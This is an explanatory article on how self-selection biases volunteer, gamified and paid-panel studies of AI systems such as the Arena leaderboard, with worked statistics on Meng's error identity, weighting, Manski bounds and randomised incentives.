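# Selection effects in volunteer and gamified human studies of AI systems

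## Who takes part in human studies of AI, and whom they stand for

Human studies of AI measure how people use, judge or respond to AI systems. Most rely on people who chose to take part, such as visitors to public websites, players of online games, contestants in events with prizes, and workers on survey platforms. A selection effect arises when this self-selection makes participants differ from the people the conclusion is about in a way that changes the conclusion.

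One example is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena combines the votes into a public ranking. Under the name LMArena, the company said it designed the ranking to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Angelopoulos, counted more than 82 million votes and told users that voting "allows us to represent people". According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the rankings when they launch a model.

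Arena's *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users as participants, and invites them to vote as often as they like. One keen visitor can therefore cast hundreds of votes, and the ranking leaves out anyone who has never heard of the site. With 82 million votes, the ranking can measure very precisely what Arena's voters prefer. Whether it also describes what people in general prefer depends on how those voters differ from everyone else, which more votes from the same group would not show.

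The target population is the group for whom a conclusion should hold, such as all users of a chatbot or all voters in a country. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, call the choice of this group a critical decision. Researchers have to make it before they can judge whether a sample is good. Five hundred professional programmers may represent the users of a coding tool well but the users of a homework helper badly. Self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, distorts a result only when people's reasons for joining are related to what the researchers are measuring. Left-handed people might join a study in unusually large numbers, for example, but if they respond to chatbots the same way right-handed people do, the result would not change.

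### Where participants come from

A volunteer sample consists of people who take part unpaid, out of interest, for fun or to learn about themselves. LabintheWild, a university-run website for online experiments, recruits such volunteers. Reinecke and Gajos explain in *LabintheWild* (2015) that each participant gets a personal results page at the end, with a comparison to other people. The site requires no sign-up, and each experiment has a slogan about what participants can learn about themselves. One experiment required people to click on dots for about five minutes, which the researchers considered tedious. They built a model to estimate a person's age from mouse movements and advertised the experiment as "Can we guess your age?"

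A gamified study takes the form of a game or contest, with scores, levels, rankings or prizes. A simple one might show players a series of photographs, ask which ones an AI system made, and display a running score. People play because the game looks fun or a friend has posted a result. In a red-teaming contest, where participants try to make an AI system misbehave, people may enter for prize money or a place on the leaderboard, and those who think they have a chance are the most likely to enter.

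A paid panel, such as the widely used Prolific, is a pool of registered people who choose studies from a list and are paid for each. According to Prolific's *Get paid to change the world*, which is addressed to prospective members, a person joins a waitlist, receives an invitation once tasks are available, spends about 15 minutes on an identity check and a practice task, and then picks tasks from a dashboard at a minimum of $8 an hour. Pay is the main draw on such platforms, though not the only one. Crowd workers who described their past long-running studies for *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) named money most often and interest in the task much less often.

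Some studies recruit both volunteers and paid workers. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), a study of what people learn while an AI system helps them, recruited unpaid visitors on LabintheWild and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both groups did the same study and could look at their results afterwards, but the workers received a dollar and a code to claim it, while the volunteers got a button for sharing the study with friends. *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* (2024), an experiment on pictures in Wikipedia articles, presents the mixture as an advantage because LabintheWild visitors and Prolific workers together would roughly mimic Wikipedia's readers, who come partly from curiosity and partly for outside rewards such as grades. This approach to recruitment is sensible because it starts from the target population and its members'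 motives.

Researchers also invite some participants directly. A team testing an AI tool for doctors might approach hospitals, and one studying software developers might write to the maintainers of known projects. These professionals get pay, early use of a tool, or the satisfaction of helping. They can decline, and the busiest or most sceptical may well do so. Such invitations are less common than one might hope. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on when people rely on AI advice, criticises the field for depending on lay users and crowd workers where people with a real stake in the decision would be more informative.

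The strictest kind of invitation produces a probability sample. Under the standard definition, given in Brick (2014), every unit in the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For example, a survey organisation might draw home addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole country and write to each address drawn. Because it knows the chances of selection, it can work out how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. But Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* points out that researchers know the chance of selecting an address, but not the chance that the person living there will join the panel or answer surveys after joining, so even a probability sample is partly self-selected.

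Prolific offers researchers a "representative sample", whose participants match a country's population on demographic traits. The term can mislead, because the participants are still all people who signed up to Prolific. A 70-year-old who takes paid surveys online stands for 70-year-olds generally, but may have little in common with them besides age.

### How participants differ

Researchers most often record participants' age, sex and country, but differences in motivation, skill and attention tend to matter more in studies of AI.

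Motivation is what the participant wants from the session. A person testing a chatbot's limits will type different things from a person who needs a letter written by noon, even if they are the same age and live in the same street. Skill covers whatever helps with the task, from basic reading to experience with AI systems. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on making AI evaluations hold outside the laboratory, mentions language skill and motivation among the things that bias online samples. Attention is how carefully someone reads and answers. Reinecke and Gajos report the common worry that some paid workers try to earn the most money for the least effort. Volunteers who came to learn something about themselves have less reason to rush, since careless answers would make their own results less accurate.

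Whether these traits make a sample better or worse depends on what the study is meant to measure. High attention is useful for measuring how well people *can* spot a fake video. But if the target population is people scrolling through their phones on a train, a sample of alert and curious players will perform too well to represent them. The traits also tend to occur together. Someone who plays a detection game for fun is probably more attentive, more practised and more eager to find fakes than the average phone user, so a researcher cannot easily tell which trait produced a high score.

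### Where selection happens

Studies can lose people at several stages between the target population and the final dataset, and the kind of loss can differ from stage to stage. In *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research*, Breen and Pan (2026) list the classic losses in surveys: the list researchers sample from may not cover everyone, some people are hard to contact, some refuse, and some drop out later. Online studies of AI have their own version of these losses.

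People can take part in a study only if they hear of it, and who hears of it can depend on chance. Between 2012 and 2014, LabintheWild received more visits from Hungary than from Canada and Germany together, and links on four Hungarian websites brought in about 130,000 visits. A bodybuilding forum brought in another 14,000. Tan, Smith and Reinecke draw on research about framing to suggest that different advertising slogans attract people with different motives. The LabintheWild slogans "Test your social intelligence!" and "Are you more Eastern or Western?" presumably appeal to somewhat different people. OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, notes that panels of self-enrolled members completely exclude people without internet access.

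People must then join the study, which may take only a click on a link or may involve a waitlist and an identity check. Each added step excludes some people who don't want to make the effort, and identity checks also exclude some who would rather not show identification.

Panel members then choose which tasks to do. According to Prolific's *How are studies distributed*, places go to whoever comes first when a researcher sets no eligibility criteria. This favours people who are near their screens when a study launches, although Prolific tries to spread studies evenly and may temporarily send fewer invitations to its most active members. Members can also filter the list by reward or length. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from chatbots that used Prolific workers as raters, notes in its limitations that people who opt into longer rating tasks may not represent a general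 lay audience. A study titled "Talk to an AI about politics" will likewise attract members who enjoy AI, politics or both, while those who dislike both will choose other studies.

Dropout also affects who ends up in the sample. LabintheWild had about 2.07 million visits in the period above and about 745,000 completed sessions, not counting people who said they had taken the same test before. Many of the missing visitors will only have glanced at the front page, which is harmless, but departures in the middle of an experiment are worse. Suppose researchers randomly assign half the participants to argue with a chatbot and half to chat with it about the weather. If people who are annoyed by the argument leave, those who remain in the arguing group will be more persuadable, and the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI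 Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, lists this kind of dropout as a threat to the comparison itself, not only to how widely it applies.

Finally, researchers exclude some people who would otherwise take part. *Testing the Testers* (2025), a comparison of tools for testing voice assistants, admitted only native English speakers in the United States, aged 18 to 50, who had had at least 90% of their earlier work on Prolific accepted by researchers. The team also stored how much of each recording a participant had listened to, so that it could check quality afterwards. These precautions are common and mostly good, since they remove people who click at random. But they can also make the sample less representative, because they remove slow readers, easily distracted people and everyone over 50, all of whom use voice assistants.

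### Experiments and the size of an effect

Many of these studies are experiments, which have a partial defence against selection effects. A treatment effect is the difference that a condition makes to an outcome. For example, the condition might be talking to a persuasive chatbot, and the outcome a person's support for a tax. The effect for one person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the support they would express after the conversation and Y(0) is the support they would express without it. Researchers can't observe both for the same person at the same moment, so they assign people to the two conditions at random and compare averages. Random assignment doesn't influence who takes part, but it makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the difference between their averages is a fair estimate of the average effect among those who took part.

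Researchers often report such an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. If support for the tax runs from 0 to 100 with an SD of 25, and the conversation raises the average by 5 points, the effect is 5/25, or 0.2 SD. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it can make the same change in opinion look larger when the sample is narrow. In a sample of like-minded people, the answers might have an SD of only 10, and the same 5-point shift would be 0.5 SD.

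A survey experiment takes place entirely within a questionnaire. Participants answer some questions, the software assigns them to read or discuss something, and they answer again. They know they are in a study and usually have nothing else to do for the ten minutes it takes. In a field experiment, people use a product or go about their lives much as usual. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) describes a field experiment in an online labour market, in which researchers varied the wage offered and measured how much work people chose to do. A chatbot company could run one by turning on a new safety warning for a random half of its users. This would reach the company's actual users, including inattentive ones, but not people who use a rival's product or none.

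### Four questions that selection affects differently

How much all this matters depends on what the researchers want to know.

Sometimes researchers only want to know whether something can happen at all, such as whether anyone can talk a model into giving instructions for a weapon. If one contestant succeeds, that shows it can, however unusual the contestant. Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) makes the general case that an artificial finding is still interesting because it can show what can occur, even if it rarely does. An unusually skilled and stubborn crowd is an advantage when looking for such possibilities, but a crowd that finds no weakness may have lacked the right people. A success also doesn't show how large the problem is. *Unjustified generalization*, a critique of how social psychologists apply their findings, calls many experiments existence proofs that X can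 cause Y under tightly controlled conditions, and warns that their design cannot show how much of Y in the world comes from X.

Asking which of two systems is better, as Arena does, depends more on who takes part, though some biases don't affect a comparison. If all the voters are harsher judges than the public, they are harsh on both models and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when different groups prefer different models. For example, 70% of programmers might prefer model A to model B, while only 40% of other people do. In a population where one person in ten is a programmer, 43% prefer A, and B wins. On a site where six voters in ten are programmers, A wins with 58%, even if everyone votes carefully and honestly.

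The size of an effect is even more sensitive to who takes part. Breen and Pan write that any sample will do if a treatment affects everyone equally and the experiment itself is sound, but that equal effects are unlikely for the things social scientists study. A chatbot may move wavering voters by several points and committed ones hardly at all, so the average depends on how many of each took part, and the experiment can get the direction right but the size badly wrong. People often need to know the size, for instance when a developer has promised to act once AI help improves novices' performance by more than some amount. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report any such figure with the population and task, the kind of AI access, the comparison condition, the period of study and the point beyond which further evidence is necessary.

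Selection does the most direct damage to studies that estimate how often something happens, such as what share of users follow bad medical advice from a chatbot or how many people fall for a cloned voice. These studies have no second group with the same bias to cancel it out. If cautious people are twice as likely to join the study as careless ones, they count double in the estimate, and the researchers will report a lower rate than the true one even though every individual measurement is correct.

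## How self-selection biases an estimate, and what weighting can repair

If cautious people join a study twice as often as careless ones, the study will report the wrong rate. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error. The paper grew out of an agency's question about whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. The formula also applies to a website that collects votes on AI models, and it explains why millions of votes can reveal very little about the people who didn't vote.

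### An exact formula for the error

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know what share of its N users prefer model A to model B. For each user, let G be 1 if the user prefers A and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the user takes part in the study and 0 if not. The share of users who take part, f, is the average of R. The company sees G only for participants, but the formula covers all N users, including those who don't take part.

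The participants' average answer is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R, because multiplying by R removes everyone who stayed away. Dividing both sums by N turns them into population averages, so the participants' average is mean(RG)/f. Subtracting the true average, mean(G), gives the error:

error = mean(RG)/f − mean(G) = [mean(RG) − f × mean(G)]/f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far taking part and preferring A go together. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Putting this in and dividing by f leaves

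error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and σ is the SD of the answers in the population. Meng assumes nothing about how the sample came about. The right side is only the left side rewritten, so the identity holds for a random sample, a poll on a website or a list of the founder's friends, as long as the recorded answers are people's real ones.

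Researchers often know f, at least roughly, and σ can't exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. But they can't estimate ρ from their own data, because R is 1 for everyone in the sample, and estimating a correlation requires some people for whom R is 0. They can calculate ρ afterwards if the true population value becomes known, as it does after an election.

Random sampling makes ρ tiny because the draw doesn't depend on anyone's answer. On average ρ is zero, and its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.00003 in a population of a billion. When people choose whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small.

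### What five million volunteers are worth

A random sample of n people has an average squared error of about σ²/n. The volunteers' squared error is ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ². Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, which is the size of random sample that would do about as well:

effective sample size ≈ (f/(1 − f))/ρ²

Suppose 5 million people volunteer out of a billion users, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is also 0.005, f/(1 − f) is 0.005025 and ρ² is 0.000025. The 5 million volunteers carry about as much information as 200 people drawn at random.

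Meng reports that audiences commonly find such reductions too extreme to believe. Translating ρ into participation rates makes them easier to understand. If the billion users are evenly split between the models, a ρ of 0.005 means that about 0.535% of those who prefer A take part, against 0.465% of those who prefer B. This small gap puts A at 53.5% among the volunteers, when the true share is 50%. The usual margin of error for 5 million answers is less than 0.05 percentage points, so the error is almost 80 times the margin that the company would publish. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

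Recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't reduce the bias. If both participation rates double, so that 10 million people take part, A still gets 53.5% and the effective sample size is still about 200. (ρ rises to about 0.007, because it depends on how many people take part as well as on who they are.) A small study of the same kind of volunteers has the same bias but is less misleading. With 200 participants, the standard error is about 3.5 points, roughly equal to the bias, so the usual 95% interval still contains the true value about 84% of the time.

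Covering a larger share of the population does help. With ρ still at 0.005, an estimate from records on 80% of the users would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 160,000. Meng compares such records with a 1% random survey to which 60% of people respond, and finds that the records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. A developer that analyses its own logs might cover that large a share of its users, but volunteer studies cover a far smaller share of the populations they study.

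A ρ of 0.005 is also realistic. Meng compared a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election with the actual votes, and found a ρ of about −0.005 for Donald Trump, whose supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the campaign's last weeks, which might have covered 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that ρ, the pool would have been only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points instead of the 0.06 points for a random sample of 2.3 million.

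Trump's real share also tended to lie further outside the survey's 95% interval in states with more voters, as the identity predicts. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2024. The errors for Trump were within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded 10 standard errors in those with the largest, such as California and Texas. The errors for Kamala Harris followed the pattern more weakly.

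All of this applies to averages. Meng left open what the equivalent would be for a maximum, which is closer to what matters when a crowd searches a model for a flaw.

### The vaccine surveys

The best-known test of the theory comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, *Nature*, 2021) compared survey estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose with official counts from January to May 2021. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran a survey through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000. By May, their estimates were 17 and 14 percentage points too high, respectively. The estimates from a far smaller online panel, run by Axios and Ipsos, stayed close to the official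 counts. In the worst case, the estimate from a week of Facebook responses was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people.

Facebook invited a random sample of its active users to the Facebook survey every day, and the researchers weighted the answers. But only around 2% of people typically respond to surveys on Facebook, so the sample depended mostly on who chose to respond. The same thing happened in India, where *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared the international version of the Facebook survey with one by the polling firm CVoter. Both overestimated first-dose uptake, and the Facebook survey was further off even though it had a median of 25,000 respondents, compared with CVoter's 2,700.

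The people who ran the American survey did not dispute that it overestimated vaccination, but they objected to the conclusion. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) reply that they built the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, and that a roughly constant bias does little harm to estimates of either. An early draft by Bradley and colleagues had put the survey's effective sample size at 20, and Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that 20 people can't rank 50 states. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on a date in March when its ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 people to match it by the summer.

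They also show that ρ can grow even when nobody's willingness to respond changes. In their model, half the population is half as likely to be vaccinated as the other half and a quarter as likely to respond. The survey estimate is always 1.2 times the true uptake, so it is 18% when true uptake is 15%, and 72% when true uptake is 60%. The error grows from 3 to 12 percentage points only because more people have been vaccinated.

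Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that some respondents may have answered falsely. The two big surveys asked people directly whether they had had the vaccine. Axios and Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible reply, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. If so, part of the 17 points came from untrue answers, which the identity would wrongly include in the selection effect. They present this as speculation, and nobody tested the two wordings on the same population.

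Both sides are right, because the Facebook survey was a poor guide to how many Americans were vaccinated but a useful one to which states were behind. Similarly, a monthly poll of a chatbot's fans could track whether opinion is rising or falling, even if the level it reports is far from the public's. This works only while the same kind of people keep answering, which is a risky assumption for a site whose audience is growing fast.

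### When the study measures an effect

Similar algebra applies to experiments. Let τ be the treatment effect for one person and π that person's probability of taking part. People with a high π turn up more often, so the participants' average effect is mean(πτ)/mean(π). Subtracting the population's average effect, mean(τ), leaves

bias = Cov(π, τ)/mean(π)

The bias is zero if everyone is equally likely to take part, if the effect is the same for everyone, or if a person's likelihood of taking part is unrelated to the size of the effect on them. Degtiar and Rose list the same three factors, which they credit to earlier work by Olsen and colleagues.

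Suppose an experiment tests a persuasive chatbot on volunteers from a population of a million people. The chatbot has no effect on half the population, and 1% of this half take part. It shifts the other half by 0.4 SD, and 3% of them take part, perhaps because people who enjoy discussing politics with a chatbot are also more open to what it tells them. The study gets 5,000 people with no effect and 15,000 with an effect of 0.4 SD, so its average effect is 0.3 SD, while the population's average is 0.2 SD. In the formula, the covariance is 0.002 and mean participation is 0.02, which gives a bias of 0.1 SD.

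Randomising inside the study doesn't remove this bias. If the researchers assign each of the 20,000 participants to a group by coin toss, about three quarters of each group will be persuadable. The comparison between the groups is fair, but neither group resembles the population, where only half are persuadable. A larger study would only make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

*A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses an experiment in which a Chinese firm asked its workers to volunteer to work from home, and researchers chose at random which of the eligible volunteers would do so. Productivity rose a lot among those who worked from home. The volunteers differed from their colleagues in commuting time and sex, and plausibly also in self-motivation, which nobody had recorded. Workers who expected to do well at home had more reason to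 volunteer, so the firm couldn't assume the same gain if everyone worked from home.

If the people keenest to try an AI tool are experts who need it least, the study will instead underestimate how much the tool helps everyone else. The formula also applies to tasks. If developers choose which tasks to bring to a trial, and their choice is related to how much AI would help, the average will be biased.

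Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, split the bias into two factors that are easier to reason about. The bias equals the amount by which a hidden trait changes the effect, times how much more common the trait is among participants than in the population. In the chatbot example, being persuadable adds 0.4 SD to the effect, and 75% of participants are persuadable, compared with 50% of the population, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 SD, as before. A researcher who has never measured persuadability can still ask whether numbers like these are plausible.

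A randomised trial with unusual participants can be further from the truth than a non-randomised comparison in a more representative group, and Degtiar and Rose cite research in which this happened. They also note that most methods for applying a result to another population adjust only for differences between people. These methods assume that the setting, the treatment and the way of measuring the outcome stay the same. That is a strong assumption when a ten-minute paid conversation stands in for months of ordinary chatbot use.

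### Weighting

The usual repair is weighting, also known as post-stratification, which counts under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on known traits.

Suppose 80% of the people who vote on two models are young, compared with 35% of the population. In the sample, 60% of the young and 40% of the old prefer model A. Without weighting, A gets 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 40%, or 56% of the vote, and wins. To match the population, each young voter gets a weight of 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44, and each old voter a weight of 0.65/0.20, or 3.25. With these weights, A gets 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 40%, or 47%, and loses. Anyone with the voters' ages could recalculate a public ranking of models in this way.

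The weighted figure is correct only if the older people who voted have the same preferences as the older people who didn't, and likewise for younger people. Statisticians call this assumption conditional exchangeability, or say that answers are missing at random given the measured traits. It could easily be false here, because older people who visit a site for comparing AI models are probably keener on technology than most people their age. If only 30% of the older people who stayed away prefer A, and nearly all older people stayed away, the true figure is about 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 30%, or 40.5%. Weighting has removed more than half of the error, but the result is still 6.5 points too high, and no one could detect this from the data.

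Weighting also requires some participants from every group that matters, a condition called positivity. If nobody over 75 votes, researchers have no votes from that group to weight more heavily. Experiments require a little less, because researchers only need to measure the traits that change the effect. For example, if a chatbot shifts the opinions of AI fans and sceptics by the same amount, the estimated effect is not biased by a sample that starts out far more favourable to AI than the public.

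Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because the quirks of a few heavily weighted people can strongly affect the result. With the weights above, 1,000 voters give a result about as noisy as 440 would without weights. Meng extends the identity to weighted averages and finds that unequal weights can increase bias in a similar way. If weighting left the correlation between participation and answer as strong as before, the error in this example would grow by a factor of about 1.5, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation by more than a third. It often does, but Meng thinks it is unlikely ever to reduce the correlation to the level of a random sample, because the weights themselves rest on guesses about why people took part.

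Weighting can even make a good estimate worse. Suppose half the population is young, and 60% of the young and 40% of the old prefer A, so 50% of the population prefers A. The sample is 75% young, which biases the estimate towards A. But in both age groups, the share of participants who prefer A is 5 percentage points lower than in the population, at 55% of the young and 35% of the old. The two biases cancel, so the raw average is 50%. Weighting by age corrects only the excess of young participants, and the estimate drops to 45%.

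*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) describes a real survey in which weighting increased the bias for one group of participants. In April 2020, Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown. About 47% of those invited online completed the survey. The agency could also look up the earnings and employment of everyone it had invited, including those who never replied, so the researchers could check the survey's estimates against those records. The group's rate of job loss was 2.1 percentage points above the population's. After weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status, the gap was 4.6 points. Weighting by traits of people's home municipalities changed little, and machine-learning methods didn't fix the bias either.

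Studies of AI that weight their samples use roughly these traits. Weighting by them did not remove the bias in a random sample of Norwegians with a response rate near one half, so it is unlikely to do so for people who came across a chatbot game on social media. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers in five leading economics journals and found that nearly half did not discuss the possibility of such bias.

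### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate worst-case bounds without assuming anything about the people who stayed away. For a yes-or-no question, the researcher finds the lowest possible share of the population that would say yes by counting every absent person as a no, and the highest by counting them all as a yes. The difference between the two bounds equals the share of people who are absent.

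In the Norwegian survey, the bounds for employment before the lockdown were 30% and 83%. The true figure was 57%, but the bounds also included almost any other plausible figure. For the 5 million volunteers out of a billion, the bounds are 0.3% and 99.8%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't take part, we can learn almost nothing from a volunteer sample about the average opinion of a large population.

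That belief can be modest, and researchers can state it openly. In the age-weighting example, someone might assume that people who stayed away differ from voters of their own age by at most 10 points. Since nearly everyone stayed away, the population figure must then be between about 37% and 57%. That range includes the true 40.5%, but it is too wide to show which model wins.

Andrews and Oster offer a similar tool for experiments. The researcher first weights by measured traits and sees how far the estimated effect moves, say from 0.30 SD to 0.27, then judges how much of the variation in people's effects those traits explain. In the simplest case, where people join because of the effect they expect, the total bias is the observed shift divided by this share. If the traits explain 30%, the total bias is 0.03/0.30, or 0.10 SD, and the population effect is 0.20 SD. The method is an approximation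 that works best for small biases, and the 30% is a matter of judgement because nobody observes individual effects. Asiaee and colleagues make that judgement easier by using a measured trait as a benchmark. A researcher can check, for example, whether the conclusion would hold if a hidden trait mattered as much as age.

### Randomised incentives

Researchers can also test for hidden selection by varying the reward for taking part. The Norwegian survey randomly assigned each invited person a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among those offered nothing and 51.6% among those offered the best chances. Because the offers were random, the invited groups were alike. If taking part had nothing to do with people's circumstances, the participants in each group should have given the same answers on average.

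Among people who took part without an incentive, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% of participants offered the best chances of a prize. Out of every 1,000 people invited, 457 took part without an incentive, and about 34 of them had applied for benefits. When offered the best chances of a prize, 516 took part, and about 54 of them had applied. The 59 additional participants therefore included about 20 applicants, or one in three. The published estimate is 32%, with a wide margin of error. These additional participants did not differ detectably from the others in age, sex, schooling or immigration status, so weighting by those traits could not have corrected for their absence.

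The calculation assumes that the prize drew people in without deterring anyone, and that it didn't change their answers. Dutz and colleagues checked the answers on benefits against official records, and 98% matched.

The higher response rate did not make the survey more accurate, either. Before the lockdown, participants who were offered nothing had earned 18% more than the population, and those with the best chances of a prize had earned 30% more. J-PAL, a research network that runs many randomised trials, used to advise researchers that a higher response rate reduces bias, but changed its advice after seeing these results.

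A study of AI could copy the design cheaply. For example, a voting platform might offer a random tenth of its visitors a small payment for their votes and compare their choices with everyone else's. A difference would show that selection matters. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a payment can only attract people who see the offer. In Norway, reminder emails and payments brought in different people and changed the make-up of the sample in opposite directions. Dutz and colleagues conclude that some people had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never seen it. When they built this distinction into their model, its estimates were closer to the truth than those from the standard methods.

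Payment may also change how people answer, which would spoil the comparison. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes methods of this kind as using incentives that affect how many people respond but not what they answer. That assumption may be harder to make in volunteer studies, whose participants joined out of interest. To avoid the problem, a platform could randomise the wording of its advertisement or the number of reminders it sends, instead of the pay.

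## Comparisons of volunteers, paid panels and probability samples

Norway's statistics agency could detect selection by checking its survey against official records. No country has official records of attitudes such as trust in chatbots, so researchers who study AI can instead give the same questions or experiment to different kinds of participants and compare the results.

In the 1960s, the psychologists Rosenthal and Rosnow began studying how volunteers differ from other people, and they collected the findings in *The Volunteer Subject* (1975). Rosnow (1993), in *The volunteer problem revisited*, recalls that they also wanted to know whether volunteers are more likely to go along with what they think the experimenter expects. A textbook chapter, *5.4 Practical Considerations*, reports that they found volunteers to be, on average, more interested in the topic than non-volunteers, better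 educated, more sociable and of a higher social class, with higher IQs and a greater need for approval.

Interest in the topic is an obvious problem for studies of AI, and the need for approval is a less obvious one. Participants usually know whether they are using an AI tool, and can often guess that the researchers hope it will help. If volunteers are keen to please, some will say it helped when it didn't. Random assignment won't remove this error, because only the group with the tool has a reason to overstate its benefit.

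These averages date from long before people could volunteer by clicking a link, so they are best treated as a list of things to check.

### Motives on a volunteer site

In *Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments*, Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke (2017) examined how people's reasons for volunteering affect their participation in studies on LabintheWild. They first asked 178 visitors an open question about why they had come. Some wanted to help science, learn about themselves or compare themselves with others, while others were bored or thought it would be fun. The researchers then had visitors rate each of these five motives on a five-point scale before taking one of three experiments. The full dataset covers 7,674 people.

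The experiments attracted people with different motives. The odds that a visitor had chosen "What is your thinking style?" over the other two experiments were 64% higher for each extra point they scored on wanting to learn about themselves. A colour vision test with the slogan "Can we guess your age?" attracted people who wanted fun. The experiments differed in both task and slogan, so we can't tell from this study which of the two attracted people.

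Bored visitors paid less attention. One version of the consent form contained a sentence asking visitors to click on its last word, and only 7.6% of the 1,999 who saw it did so. Each extra point of boredom raised the odds of failing by 44%, which would lower a pass rate of 7.6% to about 5.4%. Bored visitors were also more likely to give the same rating to every item in a list, even when one item was the reverse of the others. Visitors who wanted to help science gave identical ratings less often and were less likely to quit.

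About 20% of people who started an experiment didn't finish it, but the dropout rate was 10% for an experiment on thinking style and 38% for a test of website preferences that took twice as long. A long conversation with a chatbot could have a similarly high dropout rate, and bored participants would be among the first to leave.

Motives had much less influence on the results themselves. They didn't predict thinking style. People who wanted to compare themselves with others were slightly less consistent when they rated the same websites twice, and those who came for fun, comparison or science did slightly better on the colour test. All of these relationships were weak, at less than 0.1 SD for each SD of motive. This is fairly reassuring about differences among LabintheWild's visitors, but the data don't cover people who would never visit such a site.

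### Skill and the choice of comparison group

Unpaid, anonymous volunteers might do badly on hard tests because they face no consequences for not trying. *Is the Web as good as the lab?* (Germine, Nakayama and colleagues, 2012) examined this on TestMyBrain, a website that shows visitors how their score compares with the average. If volunteers were careless, they should have had lower scores, a wider spread of scores, or less consistent answers across parts of a test than people tested in the traditional way.

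The researchers compared 4,080 web volunteers with three published laboratory samples on a test of memory for faces. The volunteers did better than one sample, about as well as another and worse than the third. Their answers were at least as consistent as those of any laboratory sample.

The researchers then compared young female volunteers with students of the same age at Wellesley College, a selective college for women. The two groups were equally good at recognising faces and at reading emotions from people's eyes. The students were better at remembering word pairs, by about 0.4 SD according to the published test statistics, and somewhat better at remembering strings of digits. But volunteers did better on both memory tests than twins of the same age and sex from a national Australian register, by about 0.7 SD on word pairs.

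Germine and colleagues attribute the reversal to the comparison groups. Wellesley students score very highly on college entrance tests, and twins have slightly lower IQs on average than other people. Whether volunteers count as skilled therefore depends on whom they are compared with. If a team validates an AI quiz on volunteers and then checks it on students at its own university, it has compared two unusual groups, and agreement between them is weak evidence about the public.

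Excluding some participants also contributed to the good quality of the data. The analysis included only people who completed a whole set of tests, and the researchers removed another 7% to 13% for reasons such as technical problems, admitted cheating or having taken the test before.

### Paid panels

Paid participants come mainly for the money, though interest in the task matters more on some platforms than others. Crowd workers surveyed for *In Crowd Veritas* gave interest in the task as their motive for taking part in 26% of past studies on Prolific, compared with 19% across all the platforms. The Wikipedia experiment *Imagine a dragon made of seaweed* cites earlier work in which LabintheWild volunteers were more attentive than paid participants, answered more consistently and scored higher.

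*The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) explains that paid workers might be less attentive because each study pays little and their income depends mostly on how many they complete. Inattention shrinks treatment effects. If a chatbot's argument moves readers by 0.3 SD and a fifth of participants don't read it, the measured effect will be 0.24 SD. The researchers therefore ran the same economic experiments with students in a laboratory, workers on MTurk (Amazon Mechanical Turk) and members of Prolific.

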